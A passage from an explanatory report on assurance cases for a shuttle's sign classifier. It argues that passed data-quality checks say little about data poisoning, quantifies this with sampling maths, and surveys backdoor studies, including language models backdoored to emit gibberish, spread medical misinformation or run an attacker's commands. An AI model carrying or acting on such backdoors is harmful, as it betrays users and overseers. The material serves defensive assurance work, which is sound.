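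Greenwell and colleagues call this "omission of key evidence", in which an otherwise complete argument lacks something needed to establish its validity. For the shuttle, the missing item is either an assessment under the cybersecurity standard or a plain statement that none has been done. Copying the cross-reference into the safety case beside the result would at least make the gap visible.

### A search that found nothing

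A summary can easily turn "we found no poisoned images" into "there are no poisoned images", which is a different claim. In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, for example, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) tried their certification scheme on a malware detector. The scheme deals separately with the training data, the training process and the finished model. For the data, the property assessed was the "absence of poisoned samples from the training set". They checked this by adapting a technique for removing poisoned samples so that it flagged any sample that might be poisoned. It flagged none, and they marked the property as met.

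The evidence shows only that this technique flagged no samples. Concluding that no samples were poisoned requires knowing how often the technique misses poisoned samples, and the worked example doesn't include that rate.

The scheme has a partial safeguard. Anisetti and colleagues argue that the definition of a machine-learning property has to include how to verify it, and that certificates should store the evidence. Someone with the whole certificate could see that "absence" means that a particular technique found nothing. The safeguard fails if a safety case names the property without its definition, for example by saying only "certified: absence of poisoned samples".

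The scheme also allows a separate certificate for each of the three parts, and the malware detector failed the other two. Its developers had used neither of the two strengthening techniques that the scheme required during training, and the finished model classified every piece of specially altered malware in the test as harmless. That test covered attacks on a model in operation, so the result does not indicate that the training data was poisoned. However, a model could fail every attempt in an attack test and still hold a valid certificate for its data.

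The matching fallacy is arguing from ignorance, which means supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception for an argument that cites a "sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence" that found none. It can be hard to tell whether an argument commits the fallacy. In a safety case for a radioactive waste store, one of their reviewers marked a passage as arguing from ignorance, but both later agreed that its reasoning was sound.

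A poisoning filter with a known, low miss rate might qualify for the exception, at least for the kinds of attack used to measure that rate, but the shuttle's label check could not. The assessor's report might truthfully say "No signs of tampering came to light", even though the assessor only compared labels with images. If the company changes that to "the assessor found the data free of tampering", it wrongly implies that someone searched for tampering.

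### A certificate stretched over other data

The certificate applies only to the data the assessor examined, but its wording can make it seem to apply to more. Suppose the shuttle company adds 40,000 images from a fourth supplier next spring and retrains the classifier. The safety case still says "the classifier is trained on certified data". That sentence was accurate when it was written, but the certificate doesn't cover about 7% of the 540,000 images now in the dataset.

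Accidental defects in the new images may well resemble those in the old ones, particularly if the same annotators label both sets under the same instructions. But an attacker who knows the date of the assessment can wait until it is over and put all the poisoned images into the next delivery.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club addresses this in Principle 6 of its guidance, which it added to an older set of software-safety principles. Under this principle, developers must maintain the other principles through every change, reuse and redeployment, and a new use may need new evidence. Anisetti and colleagues likewise say that certification has to follow a model as it changes. A safety case that extends an old certificate to new images without giving a reason makes what Greenwell and colleagues call an unsupported assertion, a claim stated without evidence.

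The pretrained network is a different case because the certificate never covered it. "Trained on certified data" describes only the last stage of the classifier's training, and a backdoor introduced at an earlier stage can survive it.

The matching entry here is fallacious composition, which means inferring a property of the whole system from its parts without considering how the parts interact. A real European air-traffic safety case argued that the airspace was safe because each region was, but did not consider what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Both of Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers marked this as a fallacy. The shuttle company makes a similar mistake if it argues that its classifier is sound because its images are, since the classifier's behaviour also depends on the network it started from.

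### How much credit the quality evidence deserves

Data-quality work can still help against an attacker. For example, a strict accuracy requirement limits poisoning by false labels. If the shuttle's requirement were 99.99% instead of 99%, the limit would be 50 wrong labels. The attack in the example would then have failed a correct check of every label, but a clean-label attack would still have passed.

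Cleaning the data may also remove some poisoned items by chance. EASA suggests that applicants look for outliers (items unlike the rest) and keep, cap or remove them depending on how they affect the data-quality requirements. This step might remove an image with a conspicuous sticker. But the decision depends on data quality rather than suspicion of poisoning, so a strange image can stay if it doesn't worsen the quality figures.

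The best argument for giving the certificate some weight is that provenance records, traceability and access rules also help against tampering. The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists traceability (data can be linked back to its source) and history (data has an audit trail of changes) among its data properties. A quality manager uses such records to trace mistakes, and an investigator can use them to find out who tampered with a file. Rules that allow only trained staff to change labels prevent careless edits and also keep outsiders from making changes. If the shuttle company has a complete log of changes since delivery, has protected it from editing and has had someone read it, the log is good evidence that no outsider altered the images while the company held them, which is part of what the poisoning claim requires.

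EASA gives this argument some support. Under Objective IS-02, applicants should apply security controls specific to machine learning, and EASA points them to a 2021 list from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EASA says some of these controls "appear to be in line with some of the learning assurance objectives". The learning-assurance objectives include those on data quality, so an applicant could reasonably use the same record as evidence for both security and learning assurance and save some work.

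The remark is cautious, though, and doesn't specify which controls correspond to which objectives. It also leaves the other security objectives in place, including the verification of controls under IS-03. As an example of verification, EASA mentions using STRIP, a technique for detecting backdoor triggers, to check robustness against poisoning before a model enters service. The data-quality requirements of DA-04 don't include such a test.

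The shared evidence is also limited to the period the records cover. If the shuttle company's log begins at delivery, it can support the company's claim that it kept outsiders away from the images after that date, but not a claim that nobody tampered with the data at a supplier or during the training of the original network.

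## Measuring what a passed data-quality check says about poisoning

A passed data-quality check cannot prove that nobody poisoned the data, but it could be evidence against poisoning. The strength of that evidence depends on how often poisoned data would pass the same check, compared with clean data. If both would nearly always pass, a pass is very weak evidence, however careful the inspector was.

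### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the data are poisoned, divided by the probability of the same result if they are clean. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely either way, so it should not change how strongly a reader suspects poisoning. A ratio of 0.1 means poisoned data would produce the result a tenth as often as clean data would, which is substantial evidence against poisoning.

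To apply the ratio, a reader states a prior suspicion as odds and multiplies:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

Suppose an inspector draws 1,000 of the shuttle's 500,000 images at random, compares each label with its image, and passes the dataset if at most 10 labels are wrong, in line with the 99% accuracy requirement. Suppose also that annotators ordinarily mislabel 0.5% of the images, or 2,500, and that the attacker's 250 false labels are additional. The inspector should then expect 5 wrong labels in a sample of clean data and 5.5 in a sample of poisoned data.

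The actual number will vary by luck. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of finding exactly k wrong labels when λ are expected:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 10 gives a pass probability of 0.986 for clean data and 0.975 for poisoned data. The likelihood ratio is 0.975 / 0.986, or about 0.988.

A reader who initially puts the probability of this attack at 5% (an invented figure) starts with odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying by 0.988 gives odds of 0.0520, or a probability of 4.94%. A reader who started at 20% would end at 19.8%.

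A certificate that gives the number of errors found is more informative than one that records only a pass. For a count of k errors, the likelihood ratio is e^(−0.5) × 1.1^k. The 5% suspicion of poisoning would fall to 3.1% if the inspector found no errors, and to 4.9% with five errors. With ten errors the dataset would still pass, but the suspicion should rise to 7.6%.

A bigger sample does not help if the threshold stays at 1%. An inspector who checked all 500,000 images would certainly pass both the clean and the poisoned dataset, so the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1.

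### Crude attacks and small ones

The same check is very good at excluding a crude attack. If someone mislabelled 5% of the images, the inspector would expect 55 wrong labels in the sample, and the chance of finding 10 or fewer is below one in a trillion. Between the two extremes, the result depends on the size of the attack:

| False labels added by the attacker | Share of the dataset | Wrong labels expected in the sample | Probability of a pass | A 5% suspicion of this attack becomes |
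|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5 | 0.986 | (clean data, for comparison) |
| 250 | 0.05% | 5.5 | 0.975 | 4.94% |
| 2,500 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.583 | 3.0% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.118 | 0.6% |
| 25,000 | 5% | 55 | Below one in a trillion | Practically zero |

"Poisoning" therefore has no single likelihood ratio, and an author has to say which attack a figure refers to. Suppose the reader's 5% consists of 4% for the small attack and 1% for the crude one. After a pass, the total falls to 4.0%, almost entirely because the crude attack is no longer credible. A clean-label attack of any size leaves the expected number of wrong labels at 5, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the pass is not evidence for or against it.

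The check works best against the attack in the bottom row of the table, but a capable attacker is unlikely to choose that attack. Cinà and colleagues point out that flipping labels on a large scale requires control over much of the training data, and that a high share of wrong labels may make the victim suspicious.

### The chance of seeing a poisoned image

An inspector might also notice the attack directly, by spotting a stickered stop sign and realising that somebody put it there on purpose. Let p be the poisoned share of the dataset, d the chance that the inspector recognises a poisoned image when looking at one, and n the number of images inspected. The chance that any one image is both poisoned and recognised is pd. The chance that this happens at least once in n images is:

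1 − (1 − pd)^n

For the shuttle, p is 0.0005 and n is 1,000. The chance of finding at least one poisoned image is 39% if the inspector recognises every one they see (d = 1), and 5% if they recognise one in ten (d = 0.1). To have a 95% chance, the inspector needs to look at about 6,000 images if d = 1, or about 60,000 if d = 0.1.

The formula is useful only if the inspector is told to look for tampering and to report even one suspicious image, whatever the total error count. The label check only adds a stickered stop sign to that count, so 39% is not its chance of catching the attack.

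A search of that kind would be much better evidence. Suppose an inspector recognises every poisoned image and never flags a clean one. If the inspector looks at 6,000 images and finds none poisoned, the likelihood ratio is about 0.05, and the reader's 5% suspicion would fall to about 0.26%.

The value of d is the hardest of the three to defend. The formula counts each poisoned image as an independent chance to detect the attack, but an inspector who does not know that a yellow sticker matters will probably overlook every image that has one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the inspector knows about the sticker and recognises every stickered image, and a 90% chance that they recognise none. Each image still has a 10% chance of being recognised, but the chance of catching the attack can never exceed 10%, even with 60,000 images, whereas the formula would have given 95%.

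The inspector can raise p by sampling from the classes where an attack would do the most damage. If the attacker chose the speed-limit label and 50,250 images carry it, the 250 poisoned images make up 0.5% of that class. A sample of about 600 images from the class then has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image. This smaller sample is enough only if the inspector guesses the right class.

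### Assumptions behind the figures

An author who uses these calculations in a safety case should be able to defend the following assumptions:

- The inspector draws images at random, and nobody with an interest in the result can influence the draw. A supplier who chooses the sample can leave out all 250.
- The inspector judges every label correctly. A missed error lowers the count for clean and poisoned data alike.
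- The ordinary error rate is 0.5%, and the company knows this from some source other than the dataset under test. If the true rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 0.6%, the uncertainty is 500 images in either direction, twice the size of the attack.
- The attacker's false labels are on images that would otherwise have had correct ones.
- The sample is small compared with the dataset, so the Poisson formula is close enough. The exact binomial formula changes the two pass probabilities by less than 0.001.

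None of the figures covers the pretrained network.

### Experiments on classifiers

The calculations show how easily an attack of a given size passes a data-quality check, but not whether it works. Experiments provide some of that information, although researchers usually report only the effect on the model's performance, so readers must work out what the check would have found.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared crude and backdoor attacks. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set. In the crude attack, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. One classifier's accuracy on clean digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0% when 20% of the labels were wrong. In the backdoor attack, they put a small white square in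 the corner of the chosen images and relabelled them all as one class. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every test, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in 16 of the 18 tests.

Ordinary accuracy testing would have missed the backdoor. But an inspector using the shuttle's rule would almost always have rejected either dataset, because both attacks mislabeled at least 5% of the training set. The backdoor would also have unbalanced the classes, since even the smallest attack moved about 400 images into a class of about 800.

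The crude attack sometimes showed the opposite pattern. One of the three classifiers, a random forest, lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy even with 20% of its labels wrong. A label check would have exposed that attack more readily than a test of the finished model, so data-quality evidence adds useful information in this case.

*CIS-BA* (2025), a study of backdoors in object detection, tested smaller poisoning rates, closer to the shuttle's acceptance limit. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The study reported that attack success rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off above about 0.9%, while ordinary detection remained stable. If an attacker needed false labels on 0.9% of the shuttle's images, the inspector would expect 14 errors in the sample and would reject the dataset about 82% of the time.

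At a third of that rate, with false labels on 0.3% of the shuttle's images, the inspector would expect 8 errors and would pass the dataset about 82% of the time. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, reports attack success above 95% with only 0.3% of the data poisoned, in datasets where some classes have far more images than others. Traffic signs are unevenly distributed on real roads, so a representative dataset can have this imbalance too. The same paper reports that all the attacks tested struggled to keep a high success rate when the researchers made the trigger smaller and held the poisoning rate constant.

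Clean-label attacks remove even this dependence on the acceptance limit. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10% on three sets of short texts, and clean accuracy stayed around 90%. On film reviews, the attack success rate was close to 100% with only 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. On a set of hate-speech examples, it rose more slowly, from zero at 0.5% poisoning to about 60% at 10%. The paper notes that someone inspecting the texts by hand is more likely to spot the pattern at higher poisoning rates.

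An outlier check tests the items themselves, so it might find what a label check misses. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attackers who try to raise a model's overall error despite a filter that discards unusual items. They first gave the filter the exact centre of each class, an unrealistic advantage. On two image datasets, none of the attacks they considered pushed the error above 4%, even with poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean set. On film reviews, poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean set raised the error from 12% to 23%, because text has many irrelevant features in which an attacker can hide changes.

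The filter did worse when it had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error on one image dataset reached 40%. A developer who reports that "outlier screening found nothing unusual" should therefore say what the screening treated as usual, and whether an attacker could have influenced that. These attacks raised the overall error, so a test on trusted clean data would have had a good chance of revealing them.

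### Language models and very small shares

The smallest poisoning rates in recent experiments come from language models, which are trained on very large collections of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models received proportionally more clean text, and each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

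The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training.

No measure based on shares of the data would have detected these documents. If they were about as long as the rest, an inspector would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Part of each was gibberish, so anyone who read one would notice, and an automatic filter that scores every document for readability might have removed them. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave an open model called Pythia a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Its scores on eight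 benchmarks, the standard tests of a language model's abilities, stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

Medical misinformation is harder to spot than gibberish. Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study of it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of the study by the US government agency AHRQ, describes a simulated attack that implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, where the team is based, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and the most popular open-source benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

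False medical statements are accuracy defects, so in this case the poisoning would have lowered measured accuracy, but only by a thousandth of a percentage point. An inspector who could recognise every false article would need to read about 300,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one. The team had more success checking the models' output. In a simulation, its fact-checking system flagged 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models.

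### What the 2026 studies add

Souly and colleagues measured their main attack at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which may weaken a backdoor. Their simulation of this later training brought the success rate of the German-switching backdoor in Pythia close to zero. About 100 corrective examples were enough to reduce the success rate of a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 to below 30%.

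Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, which makes an assistant run an attacker's command, survives the rest of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into assistants that run commands on a computer. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once.

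With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in ordinary work, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the rare-string version to 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that had been enough for Souly and colleagues, success fell to 1.4%. That last figure comes from a single training run, and the two studies planted different behaviours, so it does not refute the earlier result. But it is a reason not to treat 250 documents as a general threshold for a working attack.

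The poisoned documents in this study read like ordinary technical writing, so a readability filter would have flagged few of them. If poisoned and clean documents were about the same length, a random sample of 1,000 documents at the 0.1% poisoning rate would have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned document, but the inspector would still have to recognise it. The largest models' average benchmark scores were 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without.

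The number of poisoned items is also a poor guide to their effect. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, and varied only which examples they used. Across three set-ups, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Researchers usually choose the poisoned examples at random, so their results can greatly understate what a careful attacker could achieve. A developer who argues that 250 images would be too few to matter would need evidence about well-chosen images, which a data-quality measure based on counts cannot provide.

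Overall performance does decline when the corruption is large enough. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text as the poisoned share grows. They found that the relative increase in perplexity approximately follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results, which vary with model size and training length. If a were 1, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would also cut the damage to a hundredth, and the damage from a very small attack would soon be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between training runs. Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares than backdoor studies do, and they did not measure whether any backdoor worked. Their result supports using overall performance to check for bulk corruption,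 but gives no reason to rely on it to detect a small backdoor.

### From language models to the shuttle's classifier

It is a coincidence that the shuttle's attacker and Souly and colleagues both used 250 items, and the language-model result is not evidence that 250 images would be enough. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a language model learns from predicting each token, whereas a classifier learns only one label per image. This suggests that an attacker would need more images than documents. However, Hu and colleagues' models went through their training text only once, while developers usually show a classifier the same images many times, which suggests that an attacker would need fewer.

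The effect of model size may not apply to the shuttle either. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model was the least vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time on it and 92.7% on the largest, and a traffic-sign classifier is usually far smaller than any of the models tested. The shuttle's company only fine-tunes a pretrained network on sign images, so its process has no direct counterpart to the later training that weakened some language-model backdoors. Access also differs, because anyone can publish a web page that a language-model developer may collect, but the shuttle's images come from three suppliers.

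The sampling formulas carry over because they depend only on the poisoned share, the chance of recognition and the sample size. The warning about ordinary performance tests also carries over, and the image experiments support it independently. It remains unknown whether a poisoned share of 0.05% would be enough to plant a backdoor in this classifier. The 0.3% in *RPP* is six times as high and applied to extremely imbalanced data.

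To investigate, the company could add 250 stickered images to a copy of its dataset and train a test classifier on it. One failed attempt would not be conclusive, because Muhamed and colleagues' results suggest that a different choice of images might succeed, and chance also affects the result. When Hu and colleagues repeated one attack on their middle-sized model three times, changing only the random starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

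## Writing the confidence argument and listing the assurance deficits

When the shuttle's data passed the label check, a reader's suspicion of a small attack fell only from 5% to 4.94%. Unless someone records this next to the certificate in the safety case, the next reader may trust the certificate too much. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) offers a way to record it by splitting the case into a safety argument, about how the developer has controlled the system's hazards, and a confidence argument, about why a sceptical reader should believe the safety argument.

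### Two arguments joined at claim points

Every claim in the safety argument must be about the system or its parts, and must have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. "The classifier recognises stop signs in rain" is such a claim. "The assessor worked independently of the suppliers" is a reason to trust some of the evidence, so it goes in the confidence argument. Certificates and test reports can appear in the safety argument only as evidence or context. Hawkins and colleagues set this rule because people who mix the two arguments tend to include anything with "any possible bearing on the safety of the system", and necessary steps get lost among the extra material.

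The two arguments meet at assurance claim points. A claim point is a label on a link in the safety argument, drawn as a small black rectangle, and it refers the reader to the confidence argument for that link. It can sit on three kinds of link:

- **An inference:** the author asserts that the supporting claims are enough to establish the claim above them.
- **A piece of context:** the author asserts that a definition, list or assumption is right for this use.
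- **A piece of evidence:** the author asserts that the evidence is sufficient for the claim.

The author has to argue that the evidence is both trustworthy (free from flaws) and appropriate (the right kind of evidence for the claim). The problem with the shuttle company's original argument is that the certificate, though trustworthy, is not appropriate evidence against poisoning. Hawkins and colleagues note that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. A company could document the assessor's accreditation, sampling method and signature at length without asking whether a label check can reveal an attacker.

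Context also needs care where an attack is possible. In Hawkins and colleagues' insulin pump example, the safety argument separates infusions the patient commanded from those the patient did not. Some pumps use Bluetooth, and the definition of "commanded" may not make clear whether an infusion triggered by a Bluetooth attack counts. The shuttle company has a similar problem with the term "training data". If its definition leaves out the data used to train the pretrained network, the network could contain a backdoor even if the argument is sound for everything it covers.

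### From a deficit to a decision

Hawkins and colleagues define an assurance deficit as any "knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". At each claim point, the confidence argument must give grounds for the assertion, identify the deficits and show that the remaining ones are too small to cause concern. The shuttle's label check is a simple example.

1. **Identify the deficit.** Suppose the assessor checked 1,000 images and found five wrong labels. The company does not know how many of the other 499,000 labels are wrong.
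2. **Judge its effect on the claim.** The company asks what it might find if it filled the gap, and how much the rest of the argument depends on the answer. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 would still contain five or fewer wrong labels about 7% of the time. The claim that at least 99% of labels are correct is therefore open to some doubt.
3. **Reduce it.** The company can change the system's design, change how it operates, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument or collect more evidence for the confidence argument. Here, the simplest option is to check another 1,000 images. If the total is then ten wrong labels in 2,000, the 7% falls to about 1%.
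4. **Justify leaving the rest.** Nobody can normally remove every deficit, so the effort should be in proportion to the risk. An author can accept a deficit by showing that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument is not very sensitive to the gap.

The remaining doubt about label accuracy is probably acceptable, since a few more random errors are unlikely to change the classifier much. But checking more labels does little to address poisoning.

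Deliberate manipulation also makes it harder to argue that counter-evidence is unlikely. In the insulin-pump example, a patient might alter the pump, and the design documents would then no longer describe it. Hawkins and colleagues accept this deficit in their example partly because patients are generally responsible and nobody has reported tampering. That may be reasonable for patients, but it would be a poor argument about a backdoor, because a successful attack may produce no reports until someone uses the trigger.

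The example also argues that the pump's own checks would probably detect tampering and raise an alarm, so the safety argument does not depend heavily on patients leaving the pump alone. This kind of reasoning is more useful against an attacker. If the shuttle follows a fixed route, for instance, the company could store a map of the stop signs and make the shuttle stop at each one, whatever the classifier reports. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a test in which a detector combined with GPS and a map identified every traffic light, but they add that the developer must argue that the map will stay up to date. The shuttle's map would also miss temporary signs and need its own protection against tampering, but a backdoor in the classifier would no longer be enough to make the shuttle drive through a mapped junction without stopping.

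### How AMLAS argues about data

The 2021 edition of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, sets out the University of York's method for machine-learning safety cases. The method has six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model, and data management is the third. The data argument joins the main safety argument at an assurance claim point, so it works as a confidence argument.

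Its top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. The developer supports this by arguing that the data requirements make it possible to build a model that meets its safety requirements, and that the data satisfies them. The argument that the data satisfies them has four parts:

- **Relevance:** the data matches the intended operating conditions. A vehicle's training images should come from a camera positioned like the vehicle's own, so aerial views would not qualify.
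- **Completeness:** the data covers the range of conditions, such as different times of day and kinds of lighting.
- **Accuracy:** the samples and their labels represent the truth. Evidence can include agreement between several annotators, expert checks on a subset and the use of diverse sources.
- **Balance:** the samples have a suitable distribution across classes and other important features. As a warning, AMLAS cites a kidney-failure model whose training data was 93.6% male.

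AMLAS never mentions data poisoning, and its data stage contains nothing about deliberate manipulation. In a note in the requirements stage, AMLAS says that developers should treat a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. The deployment stage lists "adversarial behaviours" as a possible cause of erroneous inputs, but this refers to inputs the finished model receives in operation.

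The journal version by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, keeps the same four criteria. It recommends gathering verification data with an "adversarial mindset", which here means looking for difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Its worked example, a detector that has to recognise stop signs, is close to the shuttle. The accuracy requirement is that an annotator's box around a stop sign must contain the whole sign. A stop sign with a well-drawn box and a speed-limit label would meet this requirement. The example also suggests starting from a network previously used in a driverless truck, because the two vehicles encounter similar features and training would be faster. Neither reason helps show that the truck's network is free of backdoors.

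A developer can still address poisoning within AMLAS. The data argument must justify the types of data requirement chosen. The shuttle company could use that justification to state that the four usual types do not cover manipulation, then add a fifth that does. The note on security supports this, because a backdoor that hides a stop sign affects safety. Paterson and colleagues themselves list as an open question how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective.

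Some of the accuracy evidence may also help the case against poisoning. If three people must label each image independently, one dishonest annotator will find it harder to introduce a false label. This does not protect against clean-label attacks, because the poisoned images have correct labels and all three annotators would agree on them.

### Banks and Ashmore's nine areas

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, start from an aviation software standard, DO-178C. It sets out checks on the low-level requirements that tell programmers how to implement a design. Banks and Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, treat training data as the equivalent of those requirements. They conclude that a developer needs confidence that the data:

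1. relates to the intent of the high-level requirements;
2. does not contain bias;
3. is sufficient;
4. is syntactically and semantically correct;
5. addresses normal and robustness behaviours;
6. is self-consistent;
7. conforms to standards;
8. is compatible with the target computer;
9. is verifiable.

Banks and Ashmore cover data poisoning under semantic correctness, in area 4, and call for tests for it. They refer readers to data-safety guidance for ways to reduce the risk and suggest that poisoning-detection tools could support a stronger argument.

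Self-consistency, in area 6, may also help. Banks and Ashmore say that items with the same label but very different distributions may be inconsistent. A check for this might flag the shuttle's stickered stop signs, because they look different from the other images labelled as speed limits. It would be less likely to find a clean-label attack, where the altered images still resemble others in their class.

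The source of the data, control over it and its "forensic auditability" also matter, because they help establish who could have changed it. Banks and Ashmore class these as "meta-considerations" outside the nine areas, and do not claim the list is complete.

This list is more useful than AMLAS's four criteria for thinking about attackers, because it separates conformity with standards from tests for poisoning. The shuttle's certificate would be evidence for area 7, but the company would still have to say what poisoning tests it had done for area 4. Someone might still summarise area 4 as "labels 99.5% correct" and leave out the poisoning tests.

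### The shuttle's argument before and after

The company's original argument cites the certificate for a single claim, "training data integrity is assured".

The revised argument separates the two claims that "integrity" had combined:

- **Main claim:** The training data does not make the sign classifier hazardous.
- **Context:** "Training data" means the 500,000 images, identified by their hashes, and the data used to train the original network.
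- **Quality claim:** The 500,000 images meet their data-quality requirements. The evidence is the certificate and the assessor's full report.
- **Poisoning claim:** Nobody has manipulated the training data in a way that makes the system hazardous. *Undeveloped.*

In Goal Structuring Notation, a small diamond under a claim means that the claim is undeveloped and still needs argument and evidence. The company has not yet established the main claim, because it depends on both supporting claims. The original argument was just as incomplete but did not show it, though a company may not like giving a reviewer an argument that is visibly unfinished.

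The revised argument has three assurance claim points, each with a short confidence argument.

The main claim is inferred from two supporting claims, one about training data that is hazardous by accident and one about data that someone has manipulated. One deficit in this inference is that the quality requirements may omit an important kind of accidental defect or tolerate too many errors. The company would need to argue that the requirements are sufficient, as AMLAS calls for. Even if that argument succeeds, the main claim is not established until the company has supported the poisoning claim.

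**Definition of "training data".** The hashes show which images the company used, and its development log identifies the original network. But the company does not know what data was used to train that network or who handled that data. The definition will also be out of date once new images arrive next spring. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes similar claim points for linking arguments about operation to the design-time argument. The company could use one to show where the design-time argument depends on the procedure for accepting new data.

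The certificate is trustworthy if the assessor drew the sample at random, the suppliers could not influence the selection, and the figures match the full report. It is appropriate evidence for the quality claim because that claim covers only the properties and thresholds the assessor checked. The main deficit is that the assessor estimated label accuracy from a sample.

The poisoning claim has no claim point of its own, because it has no evidence yet.

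*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a quality claim limited to what its evidence supports. A statistical technique flags traffic-sign images whose labels may be wrong, and people check those images and correct any wrong labels. The record includes the versions of the data and model, the reason the check is relevant to the claim, and a conclusion. The conclusion covers only the label faults that the developers found and corrected, and does not extend to security.

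### The shuttle's assurance deficits

The company can keep the deficits in a table, with a reference from each claim point to the rows that affect it:

| Deficit | Cause | Effect on the claim | Possible reduction | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rate of wrong labels is uncertain | The assessor checked 1,000 of 500,000 images | Slightly weakens the quality claim | Check more images | A small sampling error, with little effect on the classifier |
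| Nobody has looked for manipulation | The data-quality clause did not require it | Leaves the poisoning claim almost unsupported | Carry out a search designed to find poisoning | Attacks that the search would miss |
| The images' history before delivery is unknown | The company's log begins at delivery | The poisoning claim has no support for the period when suppliers held the images | Obtain and examine the suppliers' records | An authorised annotator could have made changes that look legitimate |
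| The origin of the pretrained network's data is unknown | The company did not train the network | The poisoning claim has no support for this data | Obtain training records, or use a network with a known history | The records may be incomplete, and a backdoor could survive fine-tuning |
| Future images may differ from those assessed | The certificate covers a fixed set of files | Neither claim will cover the new images | Compare hashes before each training run and assess every delivery | An attacker could prepare images that pass the new assessment |
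| The test images may also be poisoned | The same suppliers provided the training and test images | The test could count the backdoor's wrong answers as correct | Collect test images separately | Ordinary test images will not contain the trigger |

The company can reasonably accept what remains of the deficit in the first row. It cannot dismiss the deficits in the other rows by saying it knows of no attack, because nobody has looked for one. If it cannot reduce those deficits enough, it can make the system depend less on the classifier, for example by using the map of stop signs.

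Hawkins and colleagues also advise authors to check whether apparently separate lines of argument share a deficit. In the last row, for example, the quality assessment and the classifier's test results look like independent evidence, but both rely on images from the same three suppliers.

### Bulk and formality

An obvious objection to separate confidence arguments is the amount of material they add. Under Hawkins and colleagues' pattern, every piece of evidence needs three claims about its trustworthiness and three about its appropriateness. A safety case with 50 pieces of evidence would need 300 of these claims, plus further material for inferences and context.

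Hawkins and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that it may be impractical to write a confidence argument for every assertion in a large case and advising authors to prioritize those that matter most for reducing risk. Supporters of the method also simplify it in practice. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, call claim points on items such as the development and test data "crucial". Paterson and colleagues, several of whom worked on that paper, nevertheless omit the confidence arguments for some of the contextual documents from their diagrams for clarity.

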